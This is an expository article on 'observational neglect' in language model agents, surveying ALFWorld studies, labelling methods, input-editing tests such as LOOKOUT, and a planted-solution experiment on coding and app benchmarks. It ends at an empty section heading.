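# Observational Neglect in Language Model Agents

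## Agents in text worlds and what counts as neglect

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task one action at a time. The model chooses an action, the environment returns text describing what happened (the observation), and that text is added to the model's input before it chooses the next action. Observational neglect occurs when the agent receives an observation but proceeds as if it had not received it.

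Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, named the failure and illustrated it with a household chore. An agent needs a knife. It arrives at a table, and the observation, which is the newest line of its input, lists a knife there. The agent then writes that it still needs to find a knife, and leaves to search somewhere else. Wang and colleagues call this the predominant failure in unsuccessful runs on ALFWorld, the benchmark that supplies most of the evidence on the subject.

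### One turn of the loop

Most of these agents follow a format that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. At each step, the model outputs either an action, which is a command that the environment carries out, or a thought, which is free text that changes nothing in the environment but is added to the model's input for later steps. In symbols, the agent follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ holds all observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible outputs from the commands $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language.

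One of their published transcripts also involves a knife. The task is to put a clean one on a countertop. At the step of interest, the model's input contains, in order, two worked examples of similar tasks, a description of the kitchen with its numbered cabinets, drawers and countertops, the task, and every thought, command and reply so far. The last command was to go to countertop 2, and the last reply lists a cup, a dish sponge, a glass bottle, knife 1, a plate, a potato and a statue. The model then generates the thought, "Now I find a knife (1). Next, I need to take it." A placeholder "OK." follows, since a thought has no result to report. The model next generates the command "take knife 1 from countertop 2", and the game replies "You pick up the knife 1 from the countertop 2", which is added to the input for the next step. The agent in Wang and colleagues' example generated the opposite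 thought at the same point, after the reply that listed the knife.

The harness is the program around the model that assembles the input, runs the commands and records the replies. Harnesses differ in how much of the history, the record of past steps, they put back into the input at each step. Yao and colleagues kept all of it, including the model's thoughts. The template in *STAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, keeps less. It contains the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent observations with the actions that answered them, the current observation, and a list of the actions currently permitted. The model has to reason between one pair of tags and put its command between another. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested trained agents on this kind of input with a history of two steps, so anything older was absent.

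The list of permitted actions, or admissible-action list, is optional. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) runs ALFWorld both with and without it. When the harness supplies the list, the model can get the same fact from either the observation or the list. Chen and Chen point out, for example, that the command to take a bowl from a cabinet is on the list only if the bowl is there.

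### ALFWorld and two relatives

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) builds text games that match scenes from ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in a visual simulator. The games have six types of task. In three, the agent has to put one object somewhere, put two objects in the same place, or examine an object under a lamp. In the other three, it has to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. Objects lie in or on receptacles such as drawers, fridges and countertops, and finding the right one is usually most of the work. The test set has 140 "seen" games, set in rooms from training with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" games, set in new rooms.

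Several studies, including Chen and Chen's, stop a game after 50 steps. This limit is generous: the expert runs in Wang and colleagues' training data average about eight turns, so an agent can ignore many observations and still finish in time. Agents that fail often do so by running out of steps. *SkillFM* (2026) tested an agent on all 274 games, and all 46 failures used the full 50 steps.

The replies are terse. An agent that reaches an open receptacle gets a list of its contents, and one that reaches a closed receptacle is told only that it is closed. A successful manipulation produces a sentence confirming it. Any other command, whether it is invalid or simply changes nothing, produces "Nothing happens." Shridhar and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a deterministic agent tends to repeat the same wrong command after this reply, and they had their agent search for alternative commands when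 this happened. The reply also omits the reason a command failed. In a run from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent holding a hand towel tries to pick up a bar of soap and fails because it can carry only one thing at a time. It gets the same reply as it would for an object that can't be picked up at all.

Two other environments recur in this research. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world in which agents carry out experiments from an elementary school science curriculum. *VirtualHome* (2018) is a simulated home in which an agent performs everyday activities by running short programs of simple steps.

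### What the agent knows, and how it learns to act

An ALFWorld agent receives a description of its present location and of the effect of its last command, never of the whole house. This is partial observability. The true state of the environment, $s_t$, stays hidden, and the agent has to act on an estimate of it, its belief. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, define the belief as the probability of each possible state given the history, $b_t = P(s_t \mid h_t)$, and update it in two moves: first predict what the action will have done, then correct the prediction with the observation. Written out in the standard form, the new belief is

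$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s).$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, and the factor in front of it reweights each candidate state by how well that state fits the new observation.

For an object's location in ALFWorld, this is simple enough to work out on paper. Kumar and colleagues start with equal probability on every possible receptacle. If a search comes up empty, they set that receptacle's probability to zero and scale up the rest to sum to one. If the object turns up, they give its location probability one. With five candidate receptacles, for example, a knife starts with probability 1/5 at each. If it isn't in the cabinet, the other four rise to 1/4 each. Once an observation lists the knife on the countertop, the countertop's probability becomes 1, and there is no reason to keep searching for that knife.

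A language model agent has no such table unless someone builds one for it. In the ReAct format, the harness only appends text, and any belief the model has is implicit in how it processes that text. Researchers have to infer the belief by questioning the model or by training classifiers on its internal activations. Wang and colleagues used questions, and they attribute neglect to "belief inertia", in which a belief stays wrong after an observation has contradicted it. This is one of several competing explanations.

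Some agents in this literature are general models steered only by a prompt, like the one in Yao and colleagues' transcripts. Others are trained in the environment itself, in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect expert runs and train the model to produce the expert's output at each recorded step, given the same input. The model takes no actions of its own during SFT, so it is trained only on observations that resulted from the expert's actions.

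In reinforcement learning (RL), the model plays the games itself, and training adjusts its weights to favour the behaviour that earned more reward. In these worlds, the reward is often a single 1 or 0 at the end. The algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from a given point, while GRPO has no second network and scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same state, so that individual steps receive credit as well as whole attempts.

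### Three conditions

A step shows observational neglect if the latest observation contained information relevant to what to do next and the agent did not take it into account.

Whether an agent has neglected an observation depends on what the observation contained. "Nothing happens." indicates that a command failed but not why. If an agent with a full hand responds by reaching for a different object, it has taken the failure into account but guessed the wrong cause. An agent that issues the identical command again shows no sign of having taken the failure into account. In *State-OPD* (2026), two differently trained agents have to put two CDs in a drawer. Both pick up the first CD, try to take the second while still holding it, and get "Nothing happens." One changes its action and finishes in six turns, while the other repeats the attempt until it runs out of turns. A single retry might be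 a fair test if commands sometimes failed at random, but in standard ALFWorld they do not, and even random failures would not justify retrying until the turn limit.

Ignoring an item in an observation counts as neglect only if the item is relevant to the next step. Most of what a typical observation lists is irrelevant. The potato and the statue on countertop 2 have nothing to do with cleaning a knife, so an agent that ignores them is reading correctly. An agent that leaves the second CD on the desk while holding the first is not neglecting it either, because although the observation lists the second CD and the task requires it, it does not bear on the next step.

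The remaining condition is that the step ignored the information, which an outsider can only infer from what the agent wrote or did. Sometimes the inference is easy. Yao and colleagues also ran the knife task with an agent that produces commands and no thoughts. It picks up knife 1 from countertop 2, tries to clean it without first walking to the sink, and gets "Nothing happens." Some steps later it returns to countertop 2, and the list of objects there no longer includes the knife, because the agent is holding it. Its next command is to take knife 1 from countertop 2. It then repeats the same six commands until the transcript ends. The model, PaLM-540B, dates from 2022, and its transcripts aren't evidence of how often current models do this. But we can tell without guessing what the model believed that the second command to take the knife meets all three conditions.

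### Four failures that look similar

An agent may miss an object because it never looked, rather than because it neglected an observation. In Yao and colleagues' successful knife run, the agent finds cabinet 2 closed and moves on to cabinet 3 without opening it. If the knife had been inside, the agent would have missed it, but no observation would have mentioned it. (One could say the agent neglected the word "closed", but that would be a separate and smaller failure.) *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for actions that change the environment. It calls a failure "incomplete" if the required information never entered the agent's context, and "overlooked" if the action contradicts information already there. The second category is wider than neglect because it includes anything the agent has seen since the start of the task.

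That wider category includes forgetting. Suppose the agent passes a knife on countertop 2 at step 4, has no use for it yet, and at step 30 searches the drawers for one. With a two-step history, the old observation is no longer in the input, and the harness is at fault. With a full history, the observation is still there but far back, and Jiang and colleagues give this distance as one reason agents overlook things. Distance does not explain neglect of the latest observation. When Wang and colleagues cut the history in their failure cases to the last two turns, which kept the crucial observation, the agent still ignored it in 95% of those cases.

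Outdated memory is also different from neglect. An agent might have a note from an earlier game that knives are in drawer 1, and go there first. If the knife is elsewhere this time, the agent has relied on an outdated note but has not ignored any observation. It would be neglect only if the agent opened drawer 1, received a list with no knife on it, and tried to take the knife from there anyway. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies outdated memory on its own, in settings where databases change without notice and the agent keeps using procedures it stored earlier.

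The boundary is less clear when a new observation invalidates the memory only by implication. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then plans a cycling commute has missed the connection. This could count as neglect under the three conditions if the injury was mentioned in the message just received. In the paper's tests, however, both remarks are in long conversation records with many unrelated sessions, so a failure may equally be one of retrieval or inference. The fault can also lie outside the model. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a household agent that puts bread in the fridge to cool and then declares the task complete without taking it out, because its rule-based memory did not register the change.

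Misreading is the error closest to neglect. For example, the task calls for a knife, the observation lists a butterknife, and the agent takes the butterknife. ALFWorld treats these as different objects, so the agent loses the game unless it corrects itself. This differs from neglect because the observation clearly shaped the action, even though the agent misread it. In *SkillFM*, agents also confused cups with mugs and cloths with hand towels, and in 10 of the 46 failed games the agent picked up only objects of the wrong kind.

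### When the thought and the action disagree

In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues describe neglect as reasoning that ignores the new observation. In an appendix, they describe it as an action that fails to reflect the observation. One can occur without the other, but the knife example shows both, since the agent writes that it needs a knife and then goes to find one.

In a third version of Yao and colleagues' knife run, the agent's thought does not reflect an observation that its command uses correctly. The thoughts in this version mostly restate the current subgoal. The agent writes "I need to find a clean knife" before reaching countertop 2, and writes the same sentence again after the observation there lists knife 1. Then it takes knife 1. The repeated thought is defensible if read literally, since the knife has not been cleaned yet, but Yao and colleagues count it as an error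 and suspect that it led the model to treat the knife as already clean. A few steps later, neither the thought nor the command reflects the observation. The agent puts the knife on countertop 1 and the game confirms it, but the agent then writes that it needs to put the knife on countertop 1. It tries five more times, and each time nothing happens.

Conversely, an agent could correctly note the knife in its thought and then issue a command to go and open a drawer. The thought may not govern the command. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success in worlds like ALFWorld did not come from interleaving reasoning with action, and owed more to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. That finding concerns prompted models of its time and may not carry over to models trained to reason before they act.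 Even so, a researcher who scores thoughts and one who scores commands can report different amounts of neglect from the same run.

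## How neglect is detected

Researchers detect observational neglect in two ways. They label recordings of finished episodes, marking the steps at which the agent ignored what it had just received, to measure how often neglect occurs in ordinary runs. They also edit the agent's input and check whether its next action changes. This tests whether the text of an observation affects what the agent does, which they can't establish from a recording.

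### Labelling recorded episodes

Wang and colleagues counted the ALFWorld episodes that contained neglect, for three kinds of agent and separately for failed and successful runs.

| Agent | Failed episodes with neglect | Successful episodes with neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 20% | 10% |
| Trained with SFT | 77% | 7% |
| Trained with RL | 70% | 7% |

On these numbers, neglect is the main failure only for trained agents. Four in five failed episodes of the prompted agent contained no neglect. Training may not be the cause of this difference, because the prompted and trained agents may also use different models. In the paper's main experiments, Wang and colleagues prompt DeepSeek V3.2, a very large model, and train Qwen models with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters. They do not report how many episodes the count covers, or who or what labelled them.

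The share of failures that involve neglect also differs from the share of all games that do. If an RL agent fails 30% of its games and shows neglect in 70% of failures and 7% of successes, as in the table, then neglect occurs in about 26% of all its games (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 7%).

Some of the gap between failed and successful episodes may come from their length. An episode counts if it contains neglect anywhere, and a failed episode usually has more steps in which neglect can happen. Suppose that every step carries the same chance of neglect, that a successful run takes 8 steps and that a failed one takes 50. If 7% of successful runs contain neglect, then

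$$1 - 0.93^{50/8} \approx 0.36$$

of failed runs would contain it too, even if neglect had nothing to do with failing. That is about half of what Wang and colleagues counted for the trained agents, so length probably isn't the whole story there. For the prompted agent, the same calculation starts from 10% and predicts 48%, far above the 20% they counted. Either its successful runs were much longer than 8 steps, or it neglected observations less often per step when it was failing.

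Jiang and colleagues labelled failures as incomplete (the agent never had the information it needed) or overlooked (it already had the information). They sampled 30 failed episodes of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in ALFWorld and another 30 in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps. In ALFWorld, 20 failures were overlooked, 8 incomplete and 2 neither. In AppWorld, 10 were overlooked, 11 incomplete and 9 neither. Because the samples are small, these shares are imprecise. For example, 10 out of 30 is compatible with a true share between about 19% and 51%.

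The two benchmarks had different annotators. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each episode and chose from seven causes of failure. A failure counts as "overlooked" only if the agent called the right function and then ignored the field or row that mattered. It counts as "incomplete" if the agent never fetched the information or assumed a format it had not seen. The other four causes are faulty reasoning, misuse of a function, misreading the task, and giving up or running out of steps. Claude could assign several causes to an episode, but the tally uses only the one it picked as primary, so it omits overlooked facts that merely contributed to a failure.

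For ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues wrote a script that searches the replies for fixed phrases such as "You pick up". If the agent never saw as many target objects as the task required, the script labels the failure "incomplete". If the agent saw enough of them but failed at a later step (picking one up, cleaning, heating or cooling it as required, or putting it in the right place), the script labels the failure "overlooked". This second label covers nearly any failure after the agent has seen the target, even when the agent finds the apple at step 48 and runs out of steps, or sees a cup, takes a mug by mistake and never corrects itself. The script can also miss neglect, because it labels a failure "incomplete" when the agent ignores repeated error messages and therefore never reaches the target. The 20 out of 30 figure is a poor measure of how many failures involve neglect of the latest observation,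 though it reasonably measures how many happen after a successful search.

The third piece of evidence is a single transcript in *STAPO* of part of a failed game. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GiGPO, has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. At step 34, the agent is at a shelf that holds cd 2 and issues the command "look at cd 2". The game returns "Nothing happens." In its next thought, the agent lists its last two actions, including looking at the CD, and concludes that it needs to decide what to do next. It then issues "look at cd 2" again and gets the same message.

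This repetition counts as neglect because the reply was the latest observation, it bore directly on the next step, and the agent acted as if the command were still untried. After the second failure, the agent writes that it has "already looked at the cd 2", treating a reply that means the command did nothing as confirmation that the command worked. The command was probably never valid, since the game had earlier accepted "examine cd 1" from the same agent. The prompt also told the agent to choose from the admissible-action list, so the agent seems to have disregarded both the list and the reply.

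*STAPO* classifies the case as neglect of the interaction history, which is broader than neglect of the latest observation. Its automatic measure of neglect estimates how much the agent depends on its past by comparing the model's output with and without the goal and history in the prompt. The current observation stays in both versions, so an agent could score well while ignoring every new observation.

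### Hindsight, missing successes and written thoughts

Annotators usually know how an episode ended. Jiang and colleagues gave their annotating model an evaluation report that listed the task's requirements and the failed checks. The report makes the decisive row in a long response easy to spot, but the agent had to find that row without it. Annotators with hindsight therefore tend to label hard-to-find information as overlooked, more so in AppWorld, where responses are long, than in ALFWorld, where a typical reply is a sentence or two.

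Annotators can label a run without knowing its outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of models that debate one another, used a labelling prompt that withholds the final result and applied it to 500 successful runs. Agreement between annotators is a weaker safeguard. Three people who labelled the same 30 runs for *AgentRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, agreed almost perfectly, but people who all know that a run failed can agree on the wrong cause. Careful labelling also takes a long time. The *AgentRx* annotators needed 62.5 hours for 170 runs, or about 22 minutes per run.

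An error count that covers only failures also can't support the claim that overlooking information causes failure. GPT-5-mini won 77 of the 109 ALFWorld games on which Jiang and colleagues evaluated it, but they left those wins out of their error count. The agent may have overlooked just as much in the games it won. Wang and colleagues did count successes, and their figure of 7 to 10% shows that an agent can neglect an observation and still win.

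Another problem is the reliance on written thoughts. Wang and colleagues selected the 100 cases of neglect they studied in detail by what the agent wrote in its reasoning. Since a thought and the command that follows it can disagree, this method can miss neglect or report it where the command used the observation. It also can't cover an agent that produces commands without thoughts. Jiang and colleagues' ALFWorld script avoids this problem by looking only at commands and replies, but its rules are crude as a result.

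Better labelling would fix some of this, but a recording would still contain only one observation per step. Suppose an agent arrives at a table, receives a list of objects that includes a knife, and takes the knife. It may have done so because it read the list, because "take knife 1 from table 1" was among its permitted actions, or because it had learned that knives are usually on tables. The recording would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to change the observation and see whether the action changes.

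### A text-game agent that could not read

An early experiment of this kind predates language model agents. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) examined how far DRRN, an agent for text adventure games such as *Zork I*, relied on the meaning of the text. DRRN uses small neural networks to encode the observation $o$ and each permitted command $a$, and it learns a score $Q(o, a)$ that estimates how many points will follow from that command.

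One experiment replaced every observation and command with a hash, a number computed from the text so that changing one word produces an unrelated number. Each hash determined a fixed random vector, and the agent received only these vectors, which a person could not have used to play the game. "You are in the living room" and "You are in the large living room" became as different as any two texts in the game.

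Across 12 games, DRRN's average final score was 25% of the maximum with hashed observations and 21% with the real text. The hashed version did worse on only one game, *Zork I*, and nearly doubled the score on another. When the researchers reduced each observation to the name of the current location, the final score fell to 12%. So the agent needed to tell observations apart but didn't need to understand them, because it trained and played on the same game and could memorise which command earned points after which observation.

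The hashed agent used its observations as labels for situations, so this is not neglect. But the experiment showed that a good score in a text world is poor evidence of reading. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) qualified the result, finding that language understanding helps with some of the challenges in such games but not others. Yao and his colleagues also pointed out that the list of valid commands the agent chose from leaks information, which matters for later work. If "unlock box" is on the list, the agent can tell that there is a locked box without reading the observation.

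ALFWorld's test games differ from its training games, so an agent can't memorise them one by one. This makes the benchmark look safer than it is, because an agent can do well without memorising individual games.

### A script that solves ALFWorld

In November 2026, Chen and Chen introduced LOOKOUT, a set of tests for what an ALFWorld agent reads. It starts with a script called Patrol, which contains no language model.

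Patrol counts how often each class of object lies in each class of receptacle in the training games. In a new game, it visits receptacles in order of that frequency and opens any that are closed. At each stop it checks only whether the target object is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for the type of task. For example, if the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it, places it and finishes in ten steps.

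Patrol solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert, which has access to hidden game state, solves 90.3% of them. On the 140 seen games, Patrol fails twice. In one, the ladle it needs is on the dining table, which comes after 27 cabinets in Patrol's order. In the other, a desk and a drawer share a location, so the command to go to the desk returns "Nothing happens." and the script never inspects the desk.

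Even the one fact per stop can come from the admissible-action list instead of the observation. A second version of Patrol ignores the observation, checks the list for a command to take the target, and also solves all 134 unseen games.

A high success rate can't show that an agent reads its observations if a script can win every game without reading any. It also doesn't show that the agent tracks what its actions did. Patrol runs its fixed sequence without checking whether the bowl is in its hand. This works because a valid manipulation in standard ALFWorld always succeeds.

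Patrol's existence doesn't show that trained agents behave like it, though. Chen and Chen wrote the script with full knowledge of the task types, and an agent that learned from rewards may have learned to read carefully instead. Its success rate would look the same either way, so the rest of LOOKOUT interferes with the input.

### Editing one input at a time

Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the hand-coded expert had solved. They made a small edit to each one that changed which action was correct.

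| Situation | Edit | Consequence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receptacle does not hold the target | Add the target | Taking it becomes right | 400 |
| The receptacle holds the target | Remove the target | Taking it becomes wrong | 247 |
| A take, heat, cool or clean has just succeeded | Replace the confirmation with "Nothing happens." | The manipulation still has to be done, so moving on becomes wrong | 381 |
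| The receptacle is closed | Show it as open and empty | Opening it becomes wrong | 348 |

Each edit was applied to the observation alone, to the list of admissible actions alone, and to both together. For example, adding a bowl to the observation means inserting "a bowl 1" among the objects listed, and adding it to the action list means inserting "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". If an agent reacts as strongly to one of these edits alone as to both together, it gets its information from the source that was edited.

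The measure of the reaction is responsiveness. Take the action whose correctness the edit changes. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the agent chooses it when given the original input, and $p_1$ the probability when given the edited input. Then

$$R = s\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the edit should make the action more likely and $-1$ if less likely. An agent that fully follows the edit scores 1, one that ignores it scores 0, and one that moves in the wrong direction scores below 0.

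Chen and Chen estimate these probabilities by sampling the agent's answer eight times for each input. As an invented example, take an agent that stands at a cabinet with no bowl in it. None of its eight answers to the original input is to take a bowl. After an edit adds one, six of the eight are. The edit should raise the probability, so

$$R = +1 \times \left( \tfrac{6}{8} - \tfrac{0}{8} \right) = 0.75.$$

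Now suppose that the cabinet does hold a bowl, and the agent takes it in seven of eight samples. After an edit removes the bowl, the agent still tries to take it in two. The edit should lower the probability, so

$$R = -1 \times \left( \tfrac{2}{8} - \tfrac{7}{8} \right) = 0.625.$$

The agent in the second example couldn't have scored more than 0.875, because it took the bowl only seven times out of eight on the original input. Responsiveness therefore depends on both whether an agent reads its observations and how competent it is. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averages 0.22 when both inputs change, but it also wins only 3% of its games, and a model that rarely picks the right action can't score high. The measure is most informative for agents that usually act correctly on the original input.

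The strongest agent in the study is GiGPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GiGPO. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, its responsiveness is 0.50 when only the observation is edited, 0.25 when only the list is edited, and 0.69 when both are. So it uses its observations to some extent, and relies on them more than on the list. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same algorithm relies more on the list (0.44) than on the observation (0.24), a difference that would not be visible in the two models' success rates.

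As a control, Chen and Chen added an unrelated object or reordered the listed objects. These edits shifted GiGPO-7B's choice of actions by 0.21, on a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means no overlap. Sampling twice from the same input gave nearly the same shift, 0.20. The agent's responses to the real edits are therefore not just a reaction to any change in the text.

The averages hide how little most of the models respond to false reports of failure. When a manipulation has succeeded but both the observation and the list are edited to show that it failed, GiGPO-7B's responsiveness is 0.03, meaning it continues almost exactly as if the game had confirmed the action. Four of the other five models also score below 0.1. The exception is the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which scores 0.30, so RL on ALFWorld doesn't always produce an agent that ignores reported failures.

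### Disturbing whole episodes

A response to one edit at one step may not matter much over a whole game, so LOOKOUT also has the agents play complete games under altered conditions.

In the blind test, the harness empties every observation in the prompt, including those in the history, and leaves the admissible-action list intact. In the decoy test, the observations stay true, but at every receptacle the list includes an action for taking the target object, whether or not the object is there. Another condition combines the two. In the slip test, each valid manipulation has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the state does not change and the game returns "Nothing happens." In the hint test, the task description names a receptacle that supposedly holds the target, and the hint is true in one version and false in the other.

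Chen and Chen first ran Patrol through some of the tests to check that the tests measure what they should. With decoys on the list, the list-reading version fell from 100% to 18.7%, while the observation-reading version still won every game. With slips, the observation-reading version fell to 33.6%. That is about what one would expect, since a cleaning task takes three manipulations, all three succeed with probability $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$, and Patrol solved 29% of the cleaning games. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any manipulation that returns "Nothing happens.", Patrol went back to 100% and needed fewer than two extra steps per game. An agent therefore needs to read the outcomes of its actions to do well in this test.

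The six language models produced these success rates on the unseen games, in percent:

| Model | Normal | Slip | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | 50.7 | 41.8 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 60.5 | 52.2 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
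| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1 | 67.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 91.8 | 87.3 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

GiGPO-7B wins 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% with every observation emptied. This blind test shows that the agent can usually do without observations, because the list carries the same information. The agent still responds to edited observations when it has them, so 74.6% is not the share of games in which it ignores them. When the observations are empty and the list contains decoys, the agent has no reliable way to locate the target, and its success drops to 23.9%, not far above the 18.7% that the list-reading Patrol manages with decoys.

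The slip test comes closest to neglect as it occurs in ordinary runs. GiGPO-7B faced 403 silent failures and repeated the failed action after only 13 of them (3%), yet its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%. The agent typically goes on to the next part of the task, such as walking to the sink to clean a bowl it isn't holding, and discovers the problem when cleaning is not among its permitted actions. Going back adds 7.4 steps per episode, but the 50-step limit leaves ample room for them, so the success rate alone would suggest that the agent handles failed actions well.

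In the slip test, failing to repeat a command is the sign of neglect, although repeating one after "Nothing happens." was the sign in the *STAPO* transcript. Commands in standard ALFWorld never fail at random, so trying something else is right there. After a slip, the same command is still on the admissible-action list and has a 70% chance of working. An agent that had learned never to repeat a failed command would therefore do badly in the slip test even if it read every reply. The edited situations help to rule this out for GiGPO-7B. Its responsiveness of 0.03 means that it hardly changes its next action when the confirmation is replaced with a failure, so it is proceeding as if the action had worked rather than looking for an alternative to a retry.

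The false hint lowers GiGPO-7B's success rate by 26.9 points, or 36 of the 134 games. In every unseen game, the agent goes first to the receptacle that the hint names. This is reasonable, since the agent has no cause to distrust the hint, and one wasted visit takes only a step or two out of 50, which can't by itself lose a game. The losses must therefore come from what the agent does after it finds that the target isn't there. It may be neglecting that observation, or it may be forgetting it, because the hint stays in the task description at every step while the observation that refutes it drops out of the two-step history almost immediately. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

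A model that responds more to edits doesn't always cope better with disturbances. The GRPO model is the only one that reacts noticeably to a reported failure, yet it loses 8.3 points in the slip test, while GiGPO-7B loses 4.5. It may detect more failures but recover from them less well.

### How far the LOOKOUT results extend

All six models belong to the 2024 Qwen2.5 family and the largest has 7 billion parameters, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. None of them learned by SFT, the method with the highest share of neglect in Wang and colleagues' count. Each agent played each game only once per condition.

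The two-step history, which the agents' developers also used in training, matters too. An agent with the full record in its input might notice more easily that a bowl it believes it is holding never left the cabinet. It might also do worse, if a long record of its own behaviour makes it repeat itself. The edited situations can't reveal this second effect, because they come from the expert's games. Every agent gets the same competent history, which makes the comparison fair, but no agent is tested on the histories it creates when it is failing.

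Chen and Chen left out the admissible-action list, which would seem to force an agent to read its observations, and every model failed every game. This result is weak evidence about whether agents read their observations, because the list had supplied the exact wording of commands as well as the state of the world. GiGPO-7B, for example, wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the game's name for the place was "coffeetable 1". The same test on agents trained without the list would be more informative.

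The most serious objection is that the agents never met these disturbances in training. A valid manipulation never failed, the list never contained a decoy, and the task description never included a hint. An agent may be able to read "Nothing happens." but never have learned how to respond to it after a valid action, because its rewards never depended on checking. This possibility matters mainly to someone who wants to repair the agent, since in use the agent will carry on after a failed action whatever the cause. If the agent lacks only exposure, a modest amount of training on games with slips should teach it to respond. If that training fails, the problem is in how the model processes a new observation. As the next experiment, Chen and Chen propose fine-tuning a control agent on disturbed games and testing it again.

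## Neglect in coding, terminal and app environments

Chen and Chen found neglect in agents with at most 7 billion parameters playing a household game, but much larger models also overlook what they have just received when they work at a command line or through app interfaces. Neglect is harder to establish there because a single reply from the environment can contain dozens of lines, and it is often debatable whether a particular line mattered for the next step.

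### A planted solution

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, got around this problem by planting a complete solution to the task, whose relevance is hard to dispute, in three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified the agent has to resolve real issues from GitHub code repositories. In both, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command called "solution" to the interface and described it in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

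They counted discovery and use separately. A run counts as a discovery if the output of any command shows the planted solution, and as a use if the agent issues a command that names it, even just to open the file. The agent can do this at any later point in the run, so this test is more lenient than the one for ALFWorld, where neglect depends on the next step.

Each model attempted each task ten times. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task used the solution, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts uses it is

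$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over tasks. For a single attempt, this is just $c/n$. The table gives the single-attempt rates in percent for gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight OpenAI model, set to high reasoning effort), GLM-4.7 (from Zhipu AI) and Cohere's Command A Reasoning after fine-tuning on terminal tasks. The last column is use divided by discovery.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered | Used | Used, if discovered |
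|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.54 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

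Agents in AppWorld discover the solution almost automatically, because the prompt tells them to start by calling up the help text. In one run, gpt-oss-120b has to message the user's roommates and friends who have no Venmo account. In its thought, it lists the available apps, including "solution", then goes straight to the phone app. The model fails 57% of AppWorld tasks, even though one command would give it the answer.

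On Terminal-Bench, two of the three models used the solution in 63% of the runs in which they had discovered it. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs even under the best settings, which is too strong for this benchmark.

The planted file also differs from the knife in ALFWorld because the agent can finish the task without it. An agent that ignores the file misses a large shortcut but may still be following a sensible plan. Engländer and colleagues therefore describe the deficit as a lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning that agents don't investigate relevant things they weren't looking for.

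### What raises and lowers use

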